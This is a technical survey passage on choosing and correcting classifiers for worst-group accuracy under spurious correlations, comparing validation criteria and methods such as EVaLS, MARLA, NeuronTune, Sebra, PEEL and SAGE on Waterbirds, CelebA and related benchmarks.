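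The choice of settings can matter a great deal even for a method that refits only the last layer. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, found that the best and worst settings in their search differed in worst-group accuracy by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars.

### How group labels enter through tuning

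Many methods that train without group labels, such as JTT and SPARE, still need them for this step. Le and colleagues note that this is also true of DEDIER, which looks for overconfident predictions in a network's early layers, and of SELF, which picks the examples on which a network's predictions differ most from those of an earlier version. SELF can pick these examples without group or class labels.

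The labels are most useful when the validation set contains enough examples from the rare groups. The balanced Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, while a random sample of the same size from the training data would have about 14. At a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points with 133 images and 11.6 with 14, so a search over dozens of settings on the smaller sample would mostly pick settings that scored well by chance.

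The balanced set also helps people who don't use the group labels. Half of its waterbirds are on land, so accuracy on the waterbird class weights the two groups equally. In the training data, only 5% of waterbirds are on land, so they would barely affect the class accuracy. A criterion that works without group labels on Waterbirds may therefore fail on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

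### Worst-class accuracy

One substitute needs only class labels: accuracy on whichever class the model handles worst. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested it in a comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, with more than 10,000 trained models. (This is a different Yang from the one behind SPARE.) They asked how much worst-group accuracy one would lose by stopping training where each criterion is highest, compared with stopping at the best possible point. The losses, in points, were:

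| Dataset | Worst-class accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.0 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 19.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.8 | 2.7 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy lost the least on average, but much of its advantage over overall accuracy seems to come from class imbalance. Of the six datasets, Yang and colleagues list only MetaShift as having a spurious correlation but no class imbalance, and the advantage was 0.4 points on that dataset. On CelebA, which has both problems, the criterion still lost five points, and the loss varied a lot between models.

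CelebA is difficult because men make up only 5.7% of the blond people in its training set. Suppose a model gets 90% of blond women right. If its accuracy on blond men rises from 40% to 85%, its accuracy on the whole blond class rises only from 87.1% to 89.7%. A drop of less than three points in its accuracy on blond women would cancel that gain.

More generally, if a group makes up a share $s$ of a class and accuracy on the class is $c$, then accuracy on the group is at least

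$$1 - \frac{1-c}{s}$$

In the balanced Waterbirds validation set, $s$ is one half, so 90% accuracy on each class guarantees at least 80% on every group. The same class accuracy guarantees nothing for blond men, and guaranteeing them even 50% would require a class accuracy of 97.1%.

Yang and colleagues also compared tuning with and without validation group labels, and found that worst-class accuracy cost less than two points on average across methods. Individual methods can lose much more. On CivilComments, Gourabathina and colleagues list JTT at 51.0% when worst-class accuracy chooses the settings and at 69.3% with group labels for tuning. The gap on CelebA is even wider (48.3% against 81.1%). The figures with group labels come from JTT's own paper, so some of the difference may reflect how the networks were trained. (The figures without them match the results in *Change is Hard* to the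 decimal, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.)

### Accuracy on inferred environments

Ghaznavi and colleagues replace the classes with inferred environments. Their method, EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling), starts from a finished network and splits the validation set at random into two halves:

1. In the first half, it takes the $k$ images with the highest loss and the $k$ images with the lowest loss from each class, and refits the last layer on them.
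2. In the second half, it uses EIIL, the environment inference method of Creager and colleagues, to divide the images into two environments. Splitting these by class gives four groups in a task with two classes.
3. It repeats the refit with different values of $k$ and different penalties on the weights, and keeps the layer with the highest accuracy on its worst environment.

The 2025 version of the paper, *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, describes worst-environment accuracy as a surrogate for tuning. The best evidence for it comes from runs that changed only the groups in the second half. The figures are worst-group test accuracies:

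| Groups used to choose the settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| EIIL environments | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| Mistakes of a random last layer | 88.7% | 78.1% | 82.4% |
| Mistakes of the original network | 82.1% | 48.4% | 79.2% |

Using EIIL environments gave results within 1.5 points of those with true groups, about the variation between runs. On UrbanCars, the true groups cover only one of the two shortcuts. Using the network's own mistakes instead lost 37 points on CelebA with the same refit. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that some of the misclassified images are mislabelled or corrupted, so the criterion can favour a model that fits bad data.

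On CelebA, the EIIL environments only partly separated blond men from blond women. The share of men among blond people differed by 14.1 points between the two environments. Men are only about 6% of that class, so they made up at most about a fifth of the blond people in either environment. This partial separation was evidently enough to rank the settings. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, the reported differences were all below two points, and EVaLS is not meant for those datasets.

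The criterion works less well with other methods. Choosing AFR's settings with EIIL environments gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.6% on Waterbirds and 72.5% on CelebA, compared with 90.4% and 82.0% with true groups. DFR lost less than one point on Waterbirds and about three on CelebA, but it still used group labels for its refit.

A later test of EVaLS was also much less favourable. Gourabathina and colleagues ran it without group labels and got 80.7% on Waterbirds and 58.3% on CelebA. They say they selected settings by worst-class accuracy in this comparison, and they held out part of the training set for refitting. If they applied both choices to EVaLS, they tested its sampling step without its own selection criterion. The 27-point difference on CelebA would then be further evidence that selection matters a lot, but other differences in training could also have contributed.

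### Pseudo worst-group accuracy

The neural classification tree of Garg and colleagues sorts images into easy and hard nodes, and it can also use these nodes for selection. The method groups validation images by tracing each image's predicted node back to the corresponding node of the second round. It computes accuracy in each group and takes the lowest value as the *pseudo worst-group accuracy*. Using second-round nodes keeps the groups from becoming too small as the tree grows.

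This number helps decide how deep the tree should be. The method keeps a further round only if the pseudo worst-group accuracy is no more than a tolerance below the best value so far:

$$\text{tolerance} = z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the best value so far, $n$ is the number of images in the worst group, and $z$ is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. With $p = 0.88$ and $n = 100$, the square root is 0.0325 and the tolerance is about 6.4 points, so the tree keeps the new round if it scores at least 81.6%. With 1,000 images the tolerance would be 2.0 points. (Garg and colleagues call this a Wilson tolerance, but the Wilson interval has extra terms for small samples, and its lower end here would be 80.2%.)

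The rule tends to choose deeper trees, because a round that is actually a few points worse often passes. On the digits with few eights, it chose the third round in three of five runs, although the second round was 1.4 points better on average.

Garg and colleagues measured how well the substitute tracked true worst-group accuracy over the course of training. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the saved versions of the network in the same order:

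| Dataset | Pseudo worst-group accuracy (validation) | True worst-group accuracy (test) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.1% | 87.8% | 0.87 |
| CelebA | 70.2% | 86.1% | 0.92 |
| Digits with few eights | 78.1% | 94.4% | 0.43 |
| Colored MNIST | 79.2% | 72.3% | 0.90 |

The accuracies are for the second round. On the ISIC skin images, where the measure is AUC, the correlation was 0.71. The substitute therefore ranked versions well on three datasets, but it estimated the accuracy itself poorly, with errors of up to 16 points.

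The formula suggests a reason. All images in a predicted node have the same predicted class, so accuracy within the node is precision, the share of those predictions that are right. True worst-group accuracy measures recall, the share of a real group that the model classifies correctly. On CelebA, where people without blond hair are the large majority, even a small error rate among them puts many misclassified images in the blond nodes and lowers precision.

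Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Garg and colleagues also use the substitute to choose between different settings, but the correlations in the table only compare versions from the same run, so they don't show whether it works for that.

### Noise among many small groups

Finer groups are more likely to isolate a failure, but they also make the lowest accuracy less reliable. The 20 conflicting groups in Colored MNIST average about 13 training images each. Suppose that someone scores a model on 25 groups of 13 images, and that its true accuracy is 90% on every one of them. The chance that a given group gets at most $k$ images right is

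$$F(k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{13}{j}\, 0.9^{\,j}\, 0.1^{\,13-j}$$

and the chance that all 25 groups get more than $k$ right is $(1 - F(k))^{25}$. Adding these chances for $k$ from 0 to 12 gives the average number of correct images in the lowest group, which is 9.3 out of 13, or about 71%. The model would thus appear to have a worst group 19 points below the rest when no such group exists.

This makes a real failure hard to identify. If one of the groups had a true accuracy of 70%, it would have the lowest measured accuracy, without a tie, only about 43% of the time. Larger groups help a lot. The actual Colored MNIST validation set has 6,000 images with no link between colour and class, or about 240 per group. At that size, the lowest measured accuracy among 25 equally good groups would average about 86%.

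Chance also affects the choice of settings. EVaLS tried 135 combinations of settings on Waterbirds, and the half of the validation set used for scoring had about 66 waterbirds on land. At 88% accuracy, the standard error for a group of that size is four percentage points, so the best-scoring combination probably owes part of its lead to chance.

One remedy is to find groups on one set of images and score them on another. Otherwise the result can be circular, because an error set has an accuracy of zero on the images that defined it, even if the mistakes were random. Scoring the group on new images requires a rule that decides membership without checking whether the model was right, such as the nearest cluster centre. EVaLS only partly does this, since it refits the layer on one half of the data but uses the other half both to form the environments and to score the layer.

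Another remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more groups. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 90%, the chance that it gets 9 or fewer of 13 images right is 3.4%, so such a result would be significant at the usual 5% level. But among 25 such groups, the chance of at least one result this low is 58%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which gives 0.2% for each. The model would then have to get 7 or fewer of a group's 13 images right for its accuracy on that group to count as below 90%.

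The stricter test removes most false alarms but also misses most real failures. It would flag a group with a true accuracy of 70% only 17% of the time with 13 images, compared with 78% with 50.

Setting a minimum group size avoids the noisiest scores, but it also excludes the smallest groups. A minimum of 50 examples would exclude all of Colored MNIST's conflicting groups at their training size, as well as the ten images per class in UrbanCars that break both correlations. The practical solution is to collect more examples of such groups, but that requires some idea of what they look like.

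### When an inferred group hides a failing one

More data doesn't help when an inferred group mixes two latent groups. Suppose that 160 of its 200 images come from one latent group and 40 from another, and that every other inferred group scores above 90%. Two models might do as follows:

| | Larger latent group | Smaller latent group | Inferred group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 86.0% |
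| Model B | 88% | 76% | 85.6% |

Model A's lowest score, 86%, looks acceptable, but the model fails on half of one latent group. The criterion also ranks model A above model B, even though model B does 26 points better on its worst latent group. With this mixture, a model's score improves only if it gains more than four points on the smaller group for every point it loses on the larger one. Worst-class accuracy on CelebA is an extreme case of the same problem.

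Mixing probably explains the low correlation on the digits with few eights. Garg and colleagues note that the first round already classifies many eights correctly, so those eights go to the easy node with the other digits, and the hard node no longer corresponds to the rare group.

True labels can mix groups too, if they describe only some of the shortcuts. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this with images that show an animal or a vehicle in the top half and a coloured digit or piece of clothing in the bottom half. The class depends on the top half. The kind of object in the bottom half matches the class in 75% of images, and its colour matches in up to 95%. They treated the kind of object as a known shortcut and the colour as an unknown one, then measured accuracy on the worst of all eight groups:

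| Method | Labels for the known shortcut | Colour matches in 85% | In 90% | In 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 68.3% | 50.6% | 36.8% |
| DFR | Refit and tuning | 70.7% | 60.2% | 42.7% |
| EVaLS, tuned with labels | Tuning only | 70.1% | 63.6% | 48.5% |
| EVaLS | None | 73.0% | 67.1% | 51.2% |

Tuning on inferred environments did about three points better than tuning on true labels for the wrong shortcut. The runs varied by up to five points, so only the result at 95% is clearly distinguishable from random variation. Even there, EVaLS was about 26 points below DFR with labels for both shortcuts, and its average accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 95.4% for ordinary training.

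The effect was larger on CivilComments, where Gourabathina and colleagues revealed one identity at a time. AFR tuned this way reached a worst-group accuracy of about 38%, ten points below ordinary training. The AFR paper reports 68.7% when every group is available for tuning, though that figure comes from a separate experiment.

### Predicting accuracy without class labels

All of these substitutes need validation images with known classes. Once a model is in use, even those may be missing, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. Some methods use the model's confidence, and others use its stability under small changes to the image or its agreement with other models. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between the scores each method gave the models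 and the models' true accuracies.

For Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, the test images were a known low-accuracy group: waterbirds on land, blond men, and women with disease. The methods therefore didn't have to find the worst group, only to tell which of 30 models handled it best. They mostly failed:

| Test images | Average of all ten methods | Average of five methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with added corruption | 0.75 | 0.90 |
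| PACS pictures, one category at a time | Not tested | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| CheXpert, worst group | −0.25 | −0.50 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will classify a blond man as "not blond" with high confidence, so its confidence can't be used to detect the mistake.

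Two of the methods gave nearly reversed scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.96. Both compare the proportions of predicted classes with the class proportions in the validation data. Most people in CelebA don't have blond hair, so a model that classifies every blond man as "not blond" comes closer to those proportions, and scores higher, than one that classifies them all correctly.

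The PACS row is a check on whether small or one-sided test groups are enough to cause the failure. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. Yu and colleagues tested each category separately, so all the images in a test again had the same class, but there was no strong spurious correlation. The five methods that don't need a mix of classes still ranked the models fairly well on PACS, but they did far worse on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. This supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion that spurious correlations play a key role in the failure.

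## Correcting errors without assigning groups

It is hard to tell which unlabelled group a model handles worst, but correcting the model's errors may not require knowing. If several groups fail because of the same few features, changing how the model uses those features can help all of them. Several methods therefore adjust the final layer, switch off some of the features or edit the images without assigning examples to groups.

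### How MARLA works

Gourabathina and colleagues developed a method of this kind called *misclassification aware rank-limited adaptation* (MARLA). They train a network in the ordinary way on 80% of the training set and use the other 20% to correct its final layer:

1. Each held-out example $i$ gets a score $u_i = 1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The score is therefore the total probability on the wrong classes.
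2. The score sets the example's weight, where $\gamma$ controls how strongly high scores count:

$$\mu_i = \frac{e^{\gamma u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma u_j}}$$

3. From the feature vectors $z_i$ and their weighted mean $\bar{z}$, MARLA computes a weighted covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary among the heavily weighted examples:

$$\Sigma_w = \sum_i \mu_i\,(z_i - \bar{z})(z_i - \bar{z})^\top$$

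4. It keeps the $k$ leading eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions with the most weighted variation, as the columns of $V_k$.
5. It adds a correction along those directions to the original class scores $f(x)$:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top z(x)$$

Training updates only $A$, with the same weights $\mu_i$ in the loss. $A$ has one coefficient for each direction and class, all initially zero, so the corrected model starts out identical to the original.

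At $\gamma = 4$, an example with a score of 0.9 gets $e^{4 \times 0.8}$, or about 25, times the weight of one with a score of 0.1. If a failing group makes up 1% of the held-out examples and scores 0.9, while everything else scores 0.1, the weights raise its share to 20%, and the variance along the direction that separates it from the rest grows about 16-fold. That direction may then appear among the leading ones, even if its variance was too small before.

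These weights are the same as AFR's, except that AFR also corrects for class size. But AFR refits the whole final layer, while MARLA can change it only along $k$ directions. For a common network with 2,048 features and two classes, the full layer has 4,096 weights, and a correction with $k = 4$ has eight.

The restriction seems to help a great deal. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the same procedure change the entire layer, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert, and varied much more between runs.

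### Several failures and several directions

MARLA can correct errors in several groups at once because each direction has its own coefficients. If two groups fail along different directions, correcting the first group's errors doesn't change the second group's scores, as long as the second group's features don't vary along the first group's direction. Gourabathina and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which each of $K$ minority groups needed a different direction. Worst-group accuracy recovered only when the number of directions, $k$, reached $K$. Using the leading directions of the unweighted data instead gave no improvement at any $k$. They built the data to have this structure, so the test shows that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold.

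The graded weights also reduce the dilution that limits a two-way split. We can estimate this effect from the UrbanCars error rates given earlier if we treat every prediction as fully confident. At $\gamma = 4$, the images that break both correlations would get about 4.8% of the total weight, compared with at most 2.5% under a perfect two-way split. As $\gamma$ grows, their share approaches 10%, which is their share of the mistakes.

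But groups that need opposite corrections along the same direction remain a problem. Let the background and the object in UrbanCars each be $+1$ when urban and $-1$ when country, and suppose the features encode both equally strongly. With a high $\gamma$, nearly all the weight is on misclassified images, and about 68% of those break exactly one correlation. In these images the background and the object disagree, so the leading direction is the difference between the two. An urban car with the wrong background and a country car with the wrong object both show a country background and an urban object, so they have the same position along this direction. The urban car needs a higher score for "urban" and the country car needs a lower one, so a correction with $k = 1$ that helps one hurts the other.

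With $k = 2$, the correction can also change how much the model relies on the two shortcuts when they agree, which is the change needed to correct the worst group's errors. But adding directions doesn't always solve the problem. If a feature should count for one class in some images and against it in others, and no other feature distinguishes those images, no linear correction can work for both sets of images.

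Gourabathina and colleagues did not test MARLA on UrbanCars, but they tested it in their simulation with known groups and one unknown group, in which two features had opposite meanings. Using a single direction, MARLA was more accurate on the unknown group than ordinary training in ten of twelve settings. In the other two, where that group was smallest relative to the whole, MARLA was 8 and 2 points less accurate, which is within the variation between runs. These figures don't include the change in accuracy on the known groups.

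### MARLA with no, partial and complete group knowledge

The main experiments used seven datasets. With no group knowledge, worst-class accuracy chose $\gamma$ and $k$. With complete knowledge, worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data did. The worst-group test results were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MARLA, no group knowledge | Best other method without group labels | MARLA, complete knowledge |
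|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3% | 94.2% | 92.3% | 95.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 85.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 72.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.7% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 75.3% | 75.8% | 75.2% |

Without group knowledge, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets, though often by less than a point. It also depends little on group labels, which may matter more. Complete group knowledge improved its accuracy by at most 2.2 points, whereas JTT's accuracy on CelebA differed by more than 30 points between the two settings. When all groups are known, other methods can do better, such as GIC, which reached 89.4% on CelebA.

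MARLA's results on the two medical datasets, GRACE and MIMIC-IV, need careful interpretation. On GRACE, it gained only 0.9 points over ordinary training, less than its variation between runs, although JTT and AFR had lost accuracy there. On MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records, it gained 6.1 points. Ordinary training was right for 80.0% of those patients, and 20.0% of them returned to hospital within 30 days. If the task was to predict readmission, the original model may have predicted that nobody would return. MARLA's average accuracy of 81.0% would then mean that it made slightly more correct predictions of readmission than false ones, a useful but modest improvement.

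For the partial setting, Gourabathina and colleagues revealed one attribute during tuning and then tested on groups that also involved others:

| Dataset and known attribute | Ordinary training | MARLA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, age | 91.1% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GRACE, sex | 93.3% | 95.0% | 93.6% |
| MIMIC-IV, race | 72.1% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| MIMIC-IV, gender | 72.1% | 79.1% | 77.7% |
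| CheXpert, race | 41.7% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| CheXpert, gender | 41.7% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| CivilComments, Black | 48.0% | 66.1% | 67.0% |
| CivilComments, LGBTQ | 48.0% | 66.8% | 64.4% |
| CivilComments, Muslim | 48.0% | 65.2% | 64.1% |

MARLA was best in six of the nine settings, again by small margins. Some of the baseline results were odd. For example, Learning from Failure scored 91.3% on GRACE with no group knowledge but 39.7% when the age groups were known. Extra information for tuning shouldn't lower a score by 50 points, so the comparison with the weaker baselines means little.

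Like the methods based on mistakes, MARLA gives high scores to mislabelled and poisoned examples, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge. A high $\gamma$ makes this problem worse. The lowest value they tried on CivilComments was 500, at which a difference of 0.01 in the score changes the weight by a factor of about 150, so a few examples could determine the directions. The correction also can't supply a feature that the network never learned.

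### Ensembles of prototypes

Another way to cover several unknown groups is to train many classifiers that differ from each other. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) freezes the network's features and trains 15 small classifiers on them, one after another. Each classifier has one point in feature space per class, called a *prototype*, and gives an image a higher probability for the class with the nearer prototype. Each trains on a different random, class-balanced subset of the validation set. A penalty on the inner products between prototypes of the same class pushes them in different directions. The final prediction averages the 15 sets of probabilities.

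Worst-group accuracy reached 91.0% on Waterbirds and 81.9% on CelebA. With a network trained longer and with more varied images, it reached 94.1% and 84.6%. To and colleagues list these results as obtained without subgroup annotations, but they also write that they chose settings and models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which would require group labels.

Diversity accounts for only a small part of the gain. Averaged over four datasets, using 15 prototypes per class instead of one improved worst-group accuracy by a relative 3.7%, or about three percentage points at 85% accuracy, and using more than 15 didn't help further. The total gain over ordinary training was 22 points on Waterbirds and 24 on CelebA, so most of the gain probably came from the class-balanced refit and the distance-based classifier.

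Averaging also makes it hard for a single classifier that does well on a rare group to correct the ensemble's errors on that group. If one classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99% and the other 14 each give it 45%, the average is 48.6%, which is still a wrong prediction in a two-class task. To and colleagues say they have no formal theory of why diverse prototypes help. When they asked ChatGPT to describe the Waterbirds images nearest to each prototype, its descriptions included patterns in habitat and pose, which suggests that some prototypes correspond to real groups.

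### Removing features that accompany mistakes

The next two methods look for the shortcut inside the feature vector. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, give feature $i$ a score for each class $y$:

$$\delta_i^y = \text{median}(z_i \mid \text{misclassified}) - \text{median}(z_i \mid \text{correct})$$

NeuronTune scores each feature for each class by taking its median over misclassified held-out examples of that class and subtracting its median over correctly classified ones. A feature that responds to forests, for instance, tends to be higher in misclassified waterbirds, so it gets a positive score. NeuronTune sets every feature with a positive score in any class to zero and refits the final layer on class-balanced data. To choose between models without group labels, it sums the absolute scores over all features and classes and selects the model with the highest total.

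In one experiment with the same data and class balancing, removing the features raised worst-group accuracy from 82.7% to 92.2% on Waterbirds, from 53.9% to 83.1% on CelebA and from 63.4% to 72.1% on MultiNLI, but by less than a point on CivilComments. When refit on half of the validation set, NeuronTune reached 87.3% on CelebA, close to DFR with group labels.

Zheng and colleagues also found that shrinking the features to a fifth of their size, instead of removing them, gave no benefit on CelebA (71.5%, against 73.0% with no change). This makes sense because the refitted layer can undo the shrinking by using weights five times larger.

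NeuronTune might handle two shortcuts without separating the groups. In the UrbanCars estimates, 41% of the mistakes involve a conflicting background and 47% a conflicting object. Both shares are below half, so each feature's median among the mistakes would come from an image without that conflict. But if each feature has bell-shaped noise, the median would still rise by about one standard deviation for the background feature and one and a half for the object feature, which is enough because NeuronTune counts any positive score.

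The same low threshold could also remove useful features. If the scores were pure noise, half of the features would have positive scores in each class. With two classes, three quarters would have a positive score in at least one and be removed. With nine classes, as in one of Zheng and colleagues' datasets, almost all would be removed. A landbird shaped like a waterbird might also score high on the features that define waterbirds, although Zheng and colleagues argue that a feature that misleads for one class can't be essential to another.

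*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang), which did best in the 2026 UrbanCars comparison, looks for combinations of features instead of single ones. It collects the held-out examples that a model assigns to a class, both correctly and incorrectly. For example, the model may classify both waterbirds on water and landbirds on water as "waterbird", and these images share the water. The method learns $K$ directions such that the model can make the same prediction using only the part of the features along them. It then refits the final layer to classify well from the full features and badly from this part.

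On CelebA, ShortcutProbe reached 83.4%, compared with 72.2% for a refit that used only class labels on the same half of the validation set. The difference was half a point on Waterbirds and two to three points on the other three datasets. On CheXpert, even random directions improved the result somewhat, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the shortcut.

Zheng and colleagues note that $K = 6$ directions worked best on CheXpert, where three categories of race and two of gender make six combinations. This is probably a coincidence, since five directions are enough to tell six combinations apart. MARLA used between 50 and 54 directions on the same dataset, which suggests that the best number of directions does not reliably indicate the number of shortcuts.

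### Ranking examples by their reliance on shortcuts

*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks the examples in each class by how early a network learns them, a middle ground between assigning groups and using no groups at all. Once the network gives an example's correct class a high enough probability, Sebra records the example's rank and permanently removes it from training. In UrbanCars, it first removes the images the network can classify from the background. The network can then gain little more from the background, so it has to learn from the co-occurring object, and finally from the car. Within each round, Sebra also gives more weight to the examples that are currently easiest, which keeps the stages separate.

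A second network then learns from pairs of images of the same class. Training moves an image's features away from those of images with the same rank, which probably share its shortcuts, and towards those of images with a later rank, which probably don't.

Kappiyath and colleagues evaluated the ranking with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. On UrbanCars, $\tau$ was 0.85, compared with 0.12 for the order in which ordinary training learns the images. Dropping the learned examples without the extra weighting gave 0.79, so this step accounted for most of the improvement.

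A ranking can have a high $\tau$ and still rank the rarest group poorly. Among pairs of training images from different cells of the same class, 97% include an image that breaks neither correlation, and only 0.3% compare an image that breaks both with one that breaks only one. A ranking could therefore mix up all three conflicting cells and still have a high $\tau$.

The effect on accuracy is therefore more informative. Sebra raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 33.2% to 73.8%, compared with 75.7% for Group DRO with labels for both shortcuts. Accuracy on the training mix fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On a version of CelebA where the task was to recognise smiling and the shortcuts were age and gender, Sebra raised worst-group accuracy from 36.0% to 65.3%. These are strong results for two shortcuts, but Kappiyath and colleagues assumed they had a small validation set with group labels for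 choosing settings.

### Editing the shortcut itself

If someone can change a suspected shortcut in an image without changing the class, they can test whether the model relies on it without assigning images to groups. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes a method called PEEL, for propose, edit, evaluate and learn. PEEL takes a list of possible edits, such as replacing the background, and measures how much each one changes the model's scores compared with edits that should be harmless. A *validator* rejects edits that damage the object, and an audit of a small sample checks the validator. PEEL then trains the model on edited images, penalizing predictions that change under the edit, and repeats the test.

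A second version, MD-PEEL, derives the list from the classifier's mistakes. A vision-language model captions images that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and images that it classifies correctly with high confidence. A language model turns the differences between the two sets of captions into hypotheses about context, and then into editing instructions.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the edits. When MD-PEEL could choose from exact edits prepared for these datasets, worst-group accuracy was 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, higher than DFR with group labels. When an image generator made the edits, it fell to 80.0% and 72.0%. On CelebA, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background.

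Mistakes by the validator can undo the benefit. On Waterbirds with a watermark, editing the background gave a worst-group accuracy of 63.4% instead of 93.4% when 5% of the accepted edits had swapped the bird for one of the other class without changing the label.

The repair also does not carry over to shortcuts that nobody edited. *Peel, Don't Whack* tested this on pictures of cats and dogs with eight added shortcuts. After four of them were edited, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on groups where only the four unedited shortcuts conflicted.

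### SAGE does assign groups

SAGE, by Luo and colleagues, creates new images for weak subpopulations. It needs no group labels, but it forms explicit groups by clustering the CLIP features of each class with *affinity propagation*, which sets the number of clusters automatically. For each cluster, it adds a new word to an image generator's vocabulary and trains on the cluster's images so that the generator learns what the word should depict.

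SAGE then generates a set of images that favours rare clusters, adds it to the training data, and trains a network on the result. Finally, it refits the last layer on a second generated set, with equal numbers from each cluster after merging near-duplicates. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs with different backgrounds. Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA came from the refit, as the extra training images alone added only four to five points.

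Luo and colleagues report that 93.7% of Waterbirds images and 98.2% of CelebA images have the most common spurious-attribute value in their cluster. Treating each class as one cluster would already give 86.0% on Waterbirds but only 58.0% on CelebA, so the CelebA clusters do separate men from women. But blond men are only 0.9% of the CelebA images, so all of them could be in a cluster of mostly women without contradicting the 98.2%. Luo and colleagues also warn that a rare cluster may reflect pose or lighting, in which case SAGE devotes new images to a group on which the model was never failing.

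### What is lost when groups have no names

Correcting a model's errors without assigning groups doesn't show its users which groups it performed poorly on. Gourabathina and colleagues could report that accuracy for the worst group on MIMIC-IV improved from 72.1% to 78.2% because they knew the race and gender of the test patients. A hospital without that information would see only that average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 81.0%. It could not warn the affected patients' doctors, collect more data on such patients or check whether the next version of the model also performed poorly on them.

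New harm is also harder to notice when nobody has named the affected group, because users can't compare its accuracy before and after the correction. Some methods still provide evidence that users can inspect. MARLA adds its correction to the original scores as a separate term, so users can list every example whose predicted class changed and look for a pattern. MD-PEEL describes shortcuts in words, and on CelebA it identified gender as a shortcut even though its generated edits could not remove the dependence on it.

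Naming groups also has risks. Group DRO can improve results on the listed groups while worsening them on a group missing from the list, and an attribute with a visible disparity may be the wrong one to group by. Good results on every listed group can also be falsely reassuring, because the model may still do poorly on others.

These risks are greatest when the groups are used to train the model. A wrong or incomplete list of groups does much less damage in an audit, where a useless group only wastes some labelling and a missing one can be added later. One can therefore correct a model without using groups and still test it on named groups. Measuring accuracy to within five points for a group with accuracy near 75% takes about 290 labelled test images from that group.
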